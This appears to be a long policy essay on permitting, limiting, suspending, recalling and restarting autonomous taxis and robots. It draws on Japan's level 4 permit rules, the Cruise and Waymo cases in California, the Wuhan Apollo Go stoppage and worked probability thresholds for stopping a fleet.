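The wording of the limits matters as much as which limits are listed. It should be clear enough that two inspectors working independently would agree on whether a particular autonomous taxi is within its limits at a given moment.

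### Japan's permit for driverless services

Japan has allowed driverless transport services since 1 April 2023, when a revised Road Traffic Act took effect, according to City-Yuwa's *2025 Global Guide to Autonomous Vehicles Japan Chapter* (2025). The services operate at level 4, meaning that within stated conditions the system does all the driving and handles its own failures. A Japanese permit covers a particular service on a particular route, whereas Britain will authorise a vehicle or a type of vehicle.

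The operator applies to the public safety commission of the prefecture, a civilian body that oversees the local police. Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *特定自動運行に係る許可制度に関する解釈及び運用上の留意事項について* (2023), a notice on how officers should apply the national law, gives five criteria for a permit:

1. The vehicle can drive itself, and can stop safely by itself when something fails.
2. The planned service stays within the conditions set for the vehicle's automated system.
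3. The operator and its staff are likely to carry out their legal duties properly, such as responding to a crash.
4. The service is unlikely to obstruct other traffic seriously.
5. The service carries people or goods, and it benefits local residents.

Before granting a permit, the commission must consult the transport minister about the first two criteria and the mayor of every municipality on the route about the fifth. It must consult them again before approving any change to the plan, except minor ones such as a new telephone number. The commission must take a mayor's objection into account, but it makes its own overall judgement and is not bound by the objection.

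The mayor therefore has a guaranteed say on whether the service is useful, but not on whether it is safe. The fifth criterion exists because even an acceptable service may slow other traffic, and residents who put up with this should get something in return. Ito's (2022) presentation for the National Police Agency, *特定自動運行に係る許可制度の創設について*, includes a diagram of the procedure that links the mayor's role to local understanding of the service. The commission may also consult others, such as road managers, academics and residents' associations.

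Tokushima Prefecture adopted the criteria without inviting public comments. Its *審査基準・処分基準* (2023) explains that police across the country had to apply the same rules, so comments could have changed very little. This makes the mayor's role more important.

The Kagoshima police say officers should not accept vague wording, such as "daytime" for a service's hours, "luggage" for its cargo, or "not in bad weather" for its weather limit. An acceptable timetable might specify one return trip an hour from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. For weather, the police suggest excluding rain or fog so heavy that the vehicle can't detect the traffic around it. This is more precise, but an inspector on the pavement can't tell when the sensors have stopped detecting traffic. A rainfall figure from a named weather station would be easier to check.

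The permit also requires a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or watches it remotely. If the remote monitoring equipment fails, the supervisor must end the driverless operation immediately.

The commission can order the operator to correct a breach, suspend the permit for up to six months or revoke it. An operator whose permit is revoked can't get another one anywhere in Japan for five years. The chief of the local police station can act faster by provisionally suspending the permit until no later than 30 days after the incident. The chief doesn't have to hear the operator first, but must give it a chance to respond within five days.

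Kagoshima Prefectural Police tell station chiefs to use this power whenever the vehicle's own behaviour seems to have caused a crash. The chiefs can't use it if, for example, another driver hit the vehicle from behind while it waited at a red light. The commission's longer suspension requires a breach of the law or a plan that no longer meets the criteria, so a crash alone is not enough.

### The collision in Eiheiji

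A service in the town of Eiheiji received Japan's first level 4 approval of this kind on 11 May 2023, according to the country's economy ministry (METI, 2023). The service carries passengers in small electric carts along a former railway line. Under the strict conditions that Ito listed for the system in 2022, the carts had to follow a guide wire in the road at no more than 12 kilometres an hour, and they couldn't operate in bad weather, on ice or when an emergency vehicle was present.

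In late October 2023, one of the carts hit a bicycle parked beside the route. The collision injured nobody, but the service stopped. Investigators reportedly found that the recognition software had been trained on too few images of bicycles. The carts returned in March 2024, after work to improve the software.

The speed limit probably mattered more than the approval of the software. At 20 miles an hour, the cart would have had about seven times as much energy when it hit the bicycle. The limit helped whether or not anyone had predicted the gap in the software's training.

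The service stayed closed for about four and a half months, much longer than the 30 days a station chief can impose. The Kagoshima police recommend that operators stop after a crash until somebody has established the cause and taken steps to prevent another. They allow a commission to make this a permit condition. A city should include the condition from the start, because a company losing revenue on 100 taxis may be less willing to wait for an explanation than the operator of a subsidised trial in a small town.

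### One robot, one task, one site

Eide and Holt (2026) argue in *ARC* that people often confuse what a robot can do with what it is allowed to do. In their example, a care home resident asks a robot for insulin. Even if the robot could fetch it, it should refuse and call a nurse, because nobody has authorised it to give medicine. Their proposal, Autonomous Robotics Compliance (ARC), separates three decisions.

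| Decision | Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Validation of the model | Does the AI model respect physical safety limits in tests? | An AI laboratory or a group that runs benchmarks |
| Certification of the system | Does the complete robot have the abilities its field of work requires? | An independent accredited body |
| Authorisation of the operation | May this robot do this kind of task at this site? | The site's operator and a named person, subject to oversight |

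The third decision gives one robot a grant for one kind of task at one site. A robot allowed to work alone in a warehouse would need a separate grant to deliver meals in a care home, probably with closer supervision. Experience in a care home would not count towards a grant for private homes.

A grant is provisional at first, and the robot gains more freedom through supervised work. To deliver meals without constant supervision, it would need at least 400 hours on the task at that site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and no unresolved near miss or injury. When something went wrong, it would also have to follow the prescribed fallback steps, such as moving to a safe position and calling the responsible person, in at least 98% of cases. A near miss or minor injury would automatically suspend the grant, and an injury that required treatment would revoke it.

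Eide and Holt admit that they have not validated these thresholds. A robot tested for exactly 400 hours meets the intervention limit if it needs help no more than once. A robot that needs help at twice the allowed rate would average two interventions in that time, but would still meet the limit about 41% of the time. The limit can therefore rule out a very unreliable robot, but it can't reliably rule out one that is moderately worse than the standard.

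ARC has no legal force. It is a preprint from Wybe Labs, which also developed the proposed certification and authorisation schemes, and no standards body has adopted either scheme. The authorisation scheme is open for comments until 30 November 2026. The proposal does not specify which institution would issue, audit and revoke the certificates. Without strong oversight, the care home that saves on staff by using the robot would largely decide how much freedom the robot gets.

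Care technology so far fits this cautious approach, though the evidence is weak. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027), a forthcoming review, covers 93 care systems that use AI. Four had reached sustained use, and all four only alert or advise people. None of the 22 systems that prepare or take action had reached sustained use. However, four systems picked at random from the 93 would include none of those 22 about one time in three.

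### Limits enforced by software

A program can enforce part of a mandate while the robot runs, by changing or blocking any action that would break a rule. In a self-driving taxi, it could reject every route through a closed street.

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested such a program on simulated robot arms. It limited the arms' speed and force and kept them inside a workspace and out of a small forbidden zone. The researchers injected unsafe commands and ran each of six tasks 50 times with the program on and 50 times with it off. On the five tasks that used one arm, the program removed between 98.2% and 100% of violations, but the robot didn't complete any of the tasks.

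The program had made the robot safe mainly by stopping it from moving. The forbidden zone was in the middle of the space where the arm had to work. It was 10 centimetres wide, but a margin of 8 centimetres on each side widened it to 26. When the arm came too close, the program discarded the entire command. It discarded 75% to 100% of commands, depending on the task. An earlier evaluation had recorded violations but not completed tasks, so a robot that did nothing got a perfect score.

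The robot completed none of these five tasks with the program on, but it also completed none with the program off, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that the limits hindered the robot. On four of the five, untrained software controlled the arm. On the sixth task, which used two arms, success fell from 2% to zero, a difference of one attempt in 50. The program removed only 34.9% of violations on that task, partly because it monitored only one arm. The discarded commands are much better evidence of how much the limits hindered the robot.

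As limits get stricter, they generally block more of the useful actions along with the dangerous ones. A taxi that had to stop whenever a pedestrian was within two metres would rarely break a safety rule on a narrow street, but it might never reach the end, and it could block an ambulance while it waited. The city should therefore ask for both the share of dangerous actions that the program blocks and the share of ordinary trips that the taxis still complete. Qin and colleagues suggest confirming that the limits allow a movement already known to be safe, a simple check that would have revealed their mistake.

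The researchers also measured the drawbacks of checking software updates before release. Their check ran each new version and the current one 30 times, and rejected the new version if its average score was more than 10% lower. It rejected all 12 versions that the researchers had deliberately damaged, although the damage was severe enough to make this almost certain. It also rejected an average of 22.5% of the other updates, and up to half of them in one run of the experiment. The alternative, releasing every update and reversing the bad ones, caught nine of the 12 damaged versions. The three it missed were all in the same run.

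A gate seems justified for the taxis despite this drawback, because a bad update could reach every car at once. Updates that fix a known danger need a faster review, since delaying them also puts people at risk.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a broader system, again only in simulation. Before a task began, it blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions and no legitimate ones. Once the robot was working, it detected only 61.3% of violations, and only 24.8% of those in which a person came too close. The second figure was low partly because the system watched for people in only one of its four settings. Raising its sensitivity to the maximum increased overall detection to 96.4%, but part of this gain is built into the simulation, because the sensitivity level determines the chance of detection.

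The comparison suggests that software enforces permissions well when they are clear in advance, such as a list of closed streets, but is much less reliable when people move around the robot. The second study's results don't include task completion, so it is unclear whether its limits were also too strict. The two studies are also not independent, because all four researchers who wrote the robot arm study worked on the second one too.

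### Removing the people who hold the power

Limits on an operator do little good if the official who enforces them is careless or corrupt, so the city also needs a way to remove officials before their terms end. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a blockchain network, is a useful model. Arbitrum's token holders elect the council, which can change the network's software immediately in an emergency.

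Arbitrum's 2023 founding rules gave the council 12 members and required nine signatures for an emergency action. Token holders would elect six members every six months, each for a year, so that the whole council would never change at once. After an emergency, the council had to publish a report on what it had done.

The rules allowed either nine council members or the token holders to vote a member out early. In a vote of token holders, the votes for removal had to make up at least 10% of all the tokens eligible to vote and at least five-sixths of the votes cast. If holders of 4% of the tokens opposed a removal, its supporters would need 20%. Such a high threshold protects a member who has made a necessary but unpopular decision, but it can also let a few large token holders keep a bad member in office.

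A city could copy the staggered terms, the published report and the removal procedure that doesn't depend on the member's colleagues. Requiring nine signatures would be a poor way to stop a taxi fleet. If each of 12 members had a 70% chance of answering within ten minutes, at least nine would answer only 49% of the time. If any one of three officials with the same chance of answering could stop the fleet, at least one would answer 97% of the time. Requiring many signatures is more suitable for relaxing a safety rule. The electorate would also be unsuitable, since token holders need not live near the robots.

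In the example city, the permit official serves a fixed two-year term. Seven of the 13 councillors can immediately withdraw the official's power to approve a larger fleet. Removing the official takes nine votes and a published reason, such as hiding evidence, accepting money from the operator or ignoring a failed test. Stopping the fleet in good faith is never grounds for removal, even if the stop turns out to be a mistake. Otherwise, an operator that lost money from a stop could lobby the council to replace the official.

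### How limits fail

A vaguely worded permit can look restrictive while leaving the operator to set the limits. If a permit allows autonomous taxis in "the city centre in good weather", the operator decides in practice where the centre ends and how much rain is too much. It can then add one street at a time, and no single addition seems worth a dispute. One warning sign is that city staff have to check the operator's map to find out where the taxis may go.

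**Automatic renewal.** Suppose six councillors want to renew a permit, six want to end it and one is absent. The permit ends if renewing it takes seven votes, but continues if ending it takes seven. The councillors' opinions are the same either way, so whoever sets the default largely decides the result.

Japan's permit goes further because it has no expiry date and remains valid until the commission revokes it or the operator gives it up. An operator that wants a new route must go through another review, but one that changes nothing may never face a full review again, even if a school opens beside its route. The commission can add conditions when circumstances change, but only if someone notices the change.

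The Kagoshima police sometimes belong to the same group promoting a driverless service as the operator and the local government. Under the notice, officers in such cases should ask for as few documents as possible on how the service benefits residents. This reduces paperwork, but it means that the police help to judge a project they are also promoting. The mayor's opinion can have a similar weakness, because an operator may cite the municipality's support as evidence of local benefit before the commission asks the mayor about that benefit.

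National targets can add to the pressure. MLIT's *審査に必要な手続の透明性・公平性を確保するための取組* (2024) sets out the transport ministry's plan to shorten reviews that had taken about 11 months. The ministry wanted driverless services in about 50 places by fiscal 2025 and at least 100 by fiscal 2027. Clearer forms and shared results can save time without making reviews less careful, but a reviewer with a target for approvals has a reason to overlook problems.

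### A mandate that grows from 10 taxis to 100

The example city's mandate avoids these weaknesses by using limits that an outsider can check.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Scope | The named company may carry paying passengers in the listed vehicles, using software that has passed the release test |
| Operating domain | Streets on the attached map, which excludes the busiest cycling routes; at most 30 miles an hour, or 20 near schools and on the main walking routes; no driving when the city's weather station reports snow or ice |
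| Fleet cap | 10 taxis at first and never more than 100 |
| Duration | 24 months from the first paid trip |
| Reports | Injuries and blocked emergency vehicles within 24 hours; miles, late braking and unfinished trips every month |
| Expansion | The fleet passes the test for its current size, and the permit official approves the increase in writing |
| Suspension and revocation | The official may suspend the permit for a breach or a suspected danger; the council may revoke it with seven votes after hearing the operator |

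The fleet spends at least six months at each size before it can grow. At the council's limit of three injuries per 6 million miles, 10 taxis would cause an average of 0.15 injuries in six months, so having none would be very weak evidence of safety. The main test therefore checks the operator's claim that its taxis brake late near schools no more than once in 100,000 miles.

| Growth | Miles in six months | Late braking allowed | Second test |
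|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 taxis | 300,000 | 7 times | In 20 unannounced drills, the taxi gets out of a fire engine's way within three minutes |
| 30 to 60 taxis | 900,000 | 15 times | The taxis complete at least 98% of trips without human help |
| 60 to 100 taxis | 1,800,000 | 27 times | No update has reached the taxis without passing the release test |

If the operator's claim is only just true, the fleet has about a 95% chance of passing all three late-braking tests. A fleet that brakes late twice as often would have a 74% chance of passing the first test but only about a 2% chance of passing all three. The tests allow more late braking than the operator claims because even a good fleet will sometimes, by chance, brake late more often than usual over six months.

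An independent tester checks the counts using the taxis' raw data. The operator pays for all three checks before the first trip, so the tester earns the same whether the fleet passes or fails. If the fleet fails a test, its cap automatically falls to the previous size, or stays at 10 if it has not yet grown. If a taxi may have caused an injury, the fleet can't grow until the tester has explained the cause and the operator has fixed it.

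Starting with a small fleet protects people less than it might seem, because a larger fleet would reveal many faults sooner. A fleet of 100 taxis would drive 300,000 miles in about 18 days. Starting small helps most when people need time to recognise and repair a fault regardless of fleet size. Suppose a fault causes 20 injuries per million miles and takes four weeks to find and fix. Ten taxis would injure about one person in that time, while 100 would injure about nine.

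The slow start also delays any safety benefit from the taxis. Over the first 18 months, the growing fleet drives 6 million fewer miles than 100 taxis would. If the taxis are twice as safe as the human driving they replace, starting with all 100 would prevent three more injuries. A council that considers a serious hidden fault unlikely could reasonably choose shorter stages, although the tests would then detect less.

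The council schedules a vote on renewal six months before the mandate ends. Councillors receive the tester's reports before the vote, and renewal needs seven votes. If they don't renew the mandate, the cap falls to 30 taxis for a final three months and then to zero, so that passengers have time to find other transport.

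## Emergency stops and product recalls

The permit official in the example city can suspend the taxis on suspicion, but a suspension won't repair them or move a car blocking an ambulance. A dangerous robot may require four separate actions: stopping one machine, suspending a fleet, recalling a defective product and allowing a restart. The table shows who holds these powers over driverless cars in California.

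| Action | Who may act | Evidence | Speed | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or move one car | The car's software, the operator's remote staff, or police and firefighters | A failed part, or a car in the way | Seconds to minutes | A police notice to the company if the car broke a traffic law |
| Suspend or restrict a fleet | The operator, or the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | For the DMV, grounds such as an imminent hazard or a misleading safety claim | Immediately in an emergency, otherwise after 30 days' notice | A hearing, if the operator asks for one |
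| Recall a product | The manufacturer, or the federal regulator NHTSA by order | A defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk | A report within five working days of finding the defect | NHTSA follows the repairs and can question the remedy |
| Allow a restart | Whoever ordered the stop | Proof that the operator has fixed the problem | No deadline | A new restriction if the fault returns |

### The Cruise suspension

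On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. The vote followed about six hours of public comment. The commissioners knew the city's fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, said the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he voted for the companies because he believed the technology could make the roads safer.

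A week later, a Cruise taxi with a green light failed to yield to a fire engine and the two collided, one of several incidents that Electrek (2023) listed. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her before it stopped. The taxi's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed them a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

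Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, gave a somewhat different account in January 2024. It concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, but that they already knew about the dragging and had not pointed it out.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the company had misrepresented the technology's safety (Dnistran, 2023, *California Suspends GM's Cruise Robotaxis Citing Safety Risks*). Cruise could still test cars with safety drivers, and the DMV told it what steps to take to get its permits back. There was "no set time for a suspension", according to a DMV statement in Government Fleet.

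On 3 October, the DMV knew only about a crash that another driver had started, so leaving the permits in force was understandable. Its delay after 13 October is harder to defend, because by then it knew that a Cruise taxi had dragged a person and that the company hadn't said so. The driverless cars stayed on the road for another 11 days. Requiring safety drivers during that time would have protected pedestrians without shutting down the service.

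Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension. In November it recalled 950 vehicles because their software could make them pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still. It later paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine over incomplete or false reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension probably hurt Cruise far more than the penalties of about $2.1 million, so an operator tempted to hide evidence has more reason to fear a permit suspension than a fine.

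The DMV had rarely used this power. A California State Assembly paper reports only two actions against manufacturers since the state first allowed driverless cars. In one of them, in 2021, the DMV took away Pony.ai's permit after a test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign.

### California's powers since 2026

California's earlier rule, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* in the California Code of Regulations, dealt with taking a permit away, temporarily or permanently. In August 2023, the California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Under regulations adopted in April 2026, the department can now impose such a limit. It can reduce the number of cars, restrict their area or hours, keep them off certain kinds of road, or require a person in each car. It normally gives 30 days' written notice, but can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard, if the company has misrepresented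 safety information, or if the driving system is under an open federal recall.

Local emergency officials gained a narrower power, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They can send an operator an electronic order closing an area, and the operator has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The operator must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. These deadlines don't guarantee that a car will move in time. At 15 miles an hour, a taxi covers only half a mile in two minutes, and a taxi stuck behind fire engines may not move at all. The Public Utilities Commission's separate rules for passenger services did not change, according to Inside Global Tech.

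On 5 November 2026, three Waymo taxis entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the California DMV used its power to restrict Waymo's operations by banning its driverless cars from every freeway in the state (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo kept running on ordinary streets, where it has more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The company also took its cars off freeways in other states, although the DMV has no authority there (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

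The DMV acted six days after the Route 101 incident, compared with 22 days after the Cruise collision, and it restricted only the roads where the cars had failed. A regulator that can only shut down a whole service will hesitate over a fault that affects a small part of it. Even so, the ban came late in the series of incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without injuries.

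### How a US safety recall works

American law treats a fault in a vehicle's performance as a possible defect, just like a fault in its parts. Software determines how a driverless car performs, so bad driving decisions can be a defect in every car that runs the software. The legal remedy can then be a corrected version of the software, even if no car is taken to a garage. The usual recall procedure has five steps.

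1. The manufacturer notices a problem in its own records, or NHTSA notices one in complaints and crash reports.
2. The manufacturer decides whether the problem is a safety defect.
3. If it is, the manufacturer has five working days to report it to NHTSA. The report covers the vehicles affected, the estimated share with the defect, how the company found it and how it will fix it.
4. The manufacturer notifies the owners, normally within 60 days, and repairs the vehicles for free.
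5. It reports its progress to NHTSA, which can investigate whether the remedy works.

If the manufacturer denies the defect, NHTSA can demand documents, run tests and ask for a recall. It can then publish an initial decision that a defect exists, and the company and the public can respond. If NHTSA still finds a defect, it can order a recall and ask a court to enforce the order. This process can take years, and most companies declare a recall before NHTSA orders one. The law requires them to do so once they have found a safety defect, although companies call these recalls "voluntary".

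A federal recall does not by itself ban owners from driving cars they haven't repaired. California's new rules partly fill this gap. Operators must send the DMV their defect reports the same day they file them with NHTSA, and the DMV can immediately suspend the affected cars while the recall is open. Because all the cars in a robotaxi fleet may run the same software, one recall could be grounds for suspending all of them.

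This gives companies an incentive to keep quiet about a defect, because declaring it promptly gives the state a reason to suspend their fleets. Federal penalties for late reports weaken this incentive, as does California's power to suspend a company for misrepresenting safety information. The DMV can also choose a restriction milder than suspension. It would help if the department said in advance that it would normally let cars keep running when the operator had reported a fault quickly and had already taken them off the roads where the fault matters.

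### Waymo's recalls

Waymo announced at least five recalls in the year to November 2026.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Passing stopped school buses | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Entering flooded roads with higher speed limits | Weather and map restrictions |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering closed freeway construction zones | No freeway driving until an update |
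| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; no final fix yet |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Software update before the recall notice |

Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) shows how quickly a company that owns its whole fleet can act. An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio on 20 April, and Waymo had given all the affected cars an interim update by the end of that day. The company started the recall on 24 April, and NHTSA's report is dated 6 May. For these cars, the recall mostly documented a repair already under way and gave the regulator an official account to check.

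The regulators estimated that 100% of the 3,791 vehicles had the defect, meaning that every car had the faulty software, whether or not it had driven into a flood. The June recall likewise covered 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). The size of a software recall therefore reflects how widely a company installed the software and is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

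A fast remedy may also be incomplete. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reported that San Antonio crews had already pulled another empty Waymo car from high water on 4 April. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, after the interim update, because its cars were entering flooded streets.

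Problems also recurred with school buses and on freeways. Federal investigators are examining a January 2026 incident in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus, a month after the school bus recall (Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026)). Waymo stopped using freeways in May, returned in July and had problems there again by October (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026)). When an operator says it has updated 100% of its cars, the regulator still has to check whether they have stopped making the mistake.

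### When stopping causes harm

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the streets of Wuhan. According to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud system, and their software stopped them where they were, including on the city's main ring roads. The stoppage caused heavy congestion and several rear-end collisions. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Neither the emergency button nor the phone in the back seat brought help, and traffic police had to step in. Police said no injuries had been reported, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

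In San Francisco, the Cruise taxi tried to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed still. The Wuhan cars should have left the lane but stayed in it, so neither "always stop" nor "always pull over" is a safe rule. A car needs to check whether somebody is underneath it before it moves, and it needs enough onboard computing to reach a safe place without a connection. A draft compulsory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require the car's own system to handle the situation when communication or remote help fails.

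Stalled cars are a particular problem for emergency crews, because a fire engine may have no other route. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that robotaxis repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. Waymo's cars also shut down in the city during a power outage in December 2025. NHTSA addressed driverless vehicles that obstruct emergency crews in a letter of 8 July 2026. The California Assembly paper notes that public reports of failed cars in San Francisco were concentrated on downtown streets, bus and bike routes, junctions, and the 12% of streets with more than 68% of the severe and fatal crashes. The failures themselves may be less concentrated, because busy streets have more people to report a stalled car.

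Chinese authorities responded to the Wuhan stoppage by suspending Apollo Go in the city. The service was still closed on 9 July, with most of its cars under covers in remote car parks. The national government also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add cars or expand to new cities, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Two other operators, Pony.ai and WeRide, kept their existing services running. By 23 July, robotaxi authorisations were in force again, according to San Vicente's (2026) *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

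Freezing growth was sensible for companies whose cars had not failed. Passengers kept their service while regulators checked whether these companies' fleets relied on a remote connection in the same way as the one that had failed. A nationwide shutdown would have been justified only with good reason to think that they did.

### A rule for stopping under uncertainty

An official usually has to decide before anyone knows whether there is a fault. Let *p* be the probability that a dangerous fault exists, *H* the harm that stopping would avoid if it does, and *C* the cost of stopping. The cost arises whether or not the fault is real. Stopping is better on average when

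*p* × *H* > *C*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the harm is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The official should then stop the fleet even though there is probably nothing wrong with it.

Suppose a suspected fault would cause 20 extra injuries per million miles in the example city. The council values avoiding an injury at $1 million, and every mile the taxis don't drive costs passengers and the operator $1. The fleet drives 16,400 miles a day, so a one-day stop would cost $16,400. If the fault is real, the stop would avoid 0.328 injuries, worth $328,000. That benefit is 20 times the cost, so stopping the fleet is worthwhile if the probability that the fault is real is above 5%.

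An official needs to be more certain before ordering a stop that could itself hurt people. If halting 100 taxis in traffic had a one in twenty chance of injuring somebody, it would add $50,000 to the expected cost of stopping, and the threshold for acting would quadruple to about 20%. Officials can therefore stop a fleet earlier if it can park itself safely, which is a good reason to test parking before approving the fleet.

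Estimating *p* is the hard part. Suppose one day in 1,000 brings a dangerous fault, and an alarm goes off on 90% of those days but also on 1% of normal days. Out of 100,000 days, the alarm would sound on 90 dangerous days and 999 normal ones, so the probability of a real fault when it sounds is 90/1,089, or about 8%. The official should stop the taxis, even though there will be no dangerous fault about eleven times out of twelve. If false alarms were twice as common, the probability would fall to about 4%, and the official should look for more evidence first.

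An official on night duty may not do this arithmetic reliably, and nobody knows the real figures for a new fleet. The calculation is more useful when done in advance. The council can decide what value to place on an injury, and the statistician can work out which events make a fault likely enough to justify a stop. The official then only needs to know whether one of those events has happened.

Any threshold implies a price on injuries, though setting one may seem cold. A better objection is that a stop mostly burdens passengers and the operator, while pedestrians bear much of the risk of not stopping. If the council thinks that people who didn't choose to use the taxis deserve extra protection, it can give their injuries a higher value. At $2 million per injury, the threshold for an orderly stop falls to 2.5%.

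### Who may stop, and how many must agree

*Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka, 2024) proposes making it easy to pause a project and progressively harder to end it. A committee would govern each project. Just over half of its members would be users and other people the project affects, and the rest would be managers, researchers or developers.

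| Decision | Votes needed | On a committee of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in safety-critical circumstances | One person | 1 |
| Pause for another reason, partly or fully | More than 33% | 5 |
| Stop the project | More than 50% | 7 |
| Wind the project down | More than 66% | 9 |

With seven affected people and six insiders, the affected people could stop the project without insider support but would need two insiders to wind it down. Either group could pause it alone. Hundt and colleagues compare this to the red button on many robots and to Toyota's factories, where any worker can halt production. They offer the thresholds as an example designed for research and development projects, so a city would have to adapt them before using them on a fleet that already carries passengers.

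The main argument for letting one person order a pause is that a wrong pause is usually reversible and a serious injury isn't. The votes also don't account for who notices a fault first. That person may be a junior engineer or a firefighter with no time to persuade four colleagues. But the argument weakens as the pause gets longer. If the taxis are twice as safe as the driving they replace, a one-day stop causes about 0.008 extra injuries and a one-year stop causes three.

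**False alarms.** With the alarm described above, the example city would have between three and four false stops a year, costing about $60,000 in total. That is affordable, but the number of false stops grows with every person who has a button. If each person wrongly stopped the fleet on one day in 1,000, the taxis would lose about one day a year with three people and nearly five with 13. The formula also leaves out the possibility that passengers who have been stranded several times will give up on the service, and that officials will start to ignore the alarm.

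The power to order an emergency stop can be abused. A competitor might persuade an official to stop a fleet of autonomous taxis during a festival, or an official might threaten a stop to win a concession on fares. Hackers could also use a remote stop command to block a city's main roads with 100 taxis at once. Requiring several people to agree would make such abuse harder, but it would also delay genuine stops. A better safeguard is to let one official stop the fleet, but only for a short time. The official would have to give a reason within an hour, someone else would have to confirm the stop for it to continue, and nobody could repeat it on the same evidence.

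People may also fail to press the button when they should. Hundt and colleagues warn that managers can override a process like theirs, that teams become attached to their work, and that organisations may force out people who point out problems. They have no trial results showing that their thresholds overcome these problems. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging before they met the DMV, so the company did not lack people who had noticed it. An employee who expects to be fired for stopping the fleet is unlikely to stop it, so a city should make protection for such employees a condition of the permit.

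### What should be enough to restart

The formula gives the same threshold for restarting as for stopping. If a 5% probability of a fault is enough to stop the taxis, they should stay parked until the probability falls below 5%, and then return to service. Restarting is harder to justify because the alarm has given the official a specific reason to suspect a fault, and the absence of new accidents while the taxis are parked is not evidence against one.

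Engineers may need only a few hours to collect evidence that an alarm was false. Suppose they respond to the alarm with an 8% chance of a real fault by running a test that a faulty fleet would fail 90% of the time and a sound one would always pass. If the taxis pass, the probability of a fault drops to about 0.9%, and keeping them parked is no longer justified.

Once a fault is confirmed, the question becomes whether the repair works. For example, Waymo recorded 11 closed-lane incidents on freeways in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If a new repair did nothing and the cars drove as much as before, they would have about a 5% chance of going 11 days without an incident, so a run that long would be fairly good evidence that the repair had some effect. It would take about 109 days without an incident to show with the same confidence that the repair had cut the incident rate by at least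 90%.

The real figures should be higher, because the incidents came in clusters. Three taxis entered the same construction zone on 5 November, so the cars may have faced only a few confusing closures in the period. Waymo can shorten the wait by driving test cars through many closures with trained people at the wheel. It told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with people behind the wheel.

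The DMV has said that Waymo must show its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. It has not said publicly how many closures the cars must handle or how many mistakes it would accept. If the condition is vague, the regulator can keep changing what it requires, and a company with political support can argue that almost any improvement is enough. The regulator should set a specific condition when it imposes the stop, before either side knows the test results.

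Regulators should also take an operator's earlier repairs into account. The DMV pointed out that the November incidents happened despite a previous restriction and after corrective measures. A failed first repair is a reason to doubt the second, so the operator should then have to pass a longer test.

### Stopping and restarting the example city's taxis

The city lets police and firefighters stop or move any single taxi, and the operator's remote staff must answer them within 30 seconds. After any contact with a person, the taxi stays still until somebody has checked, on the spot or through a camera with a clear view, that nobody is underneath or beside it.

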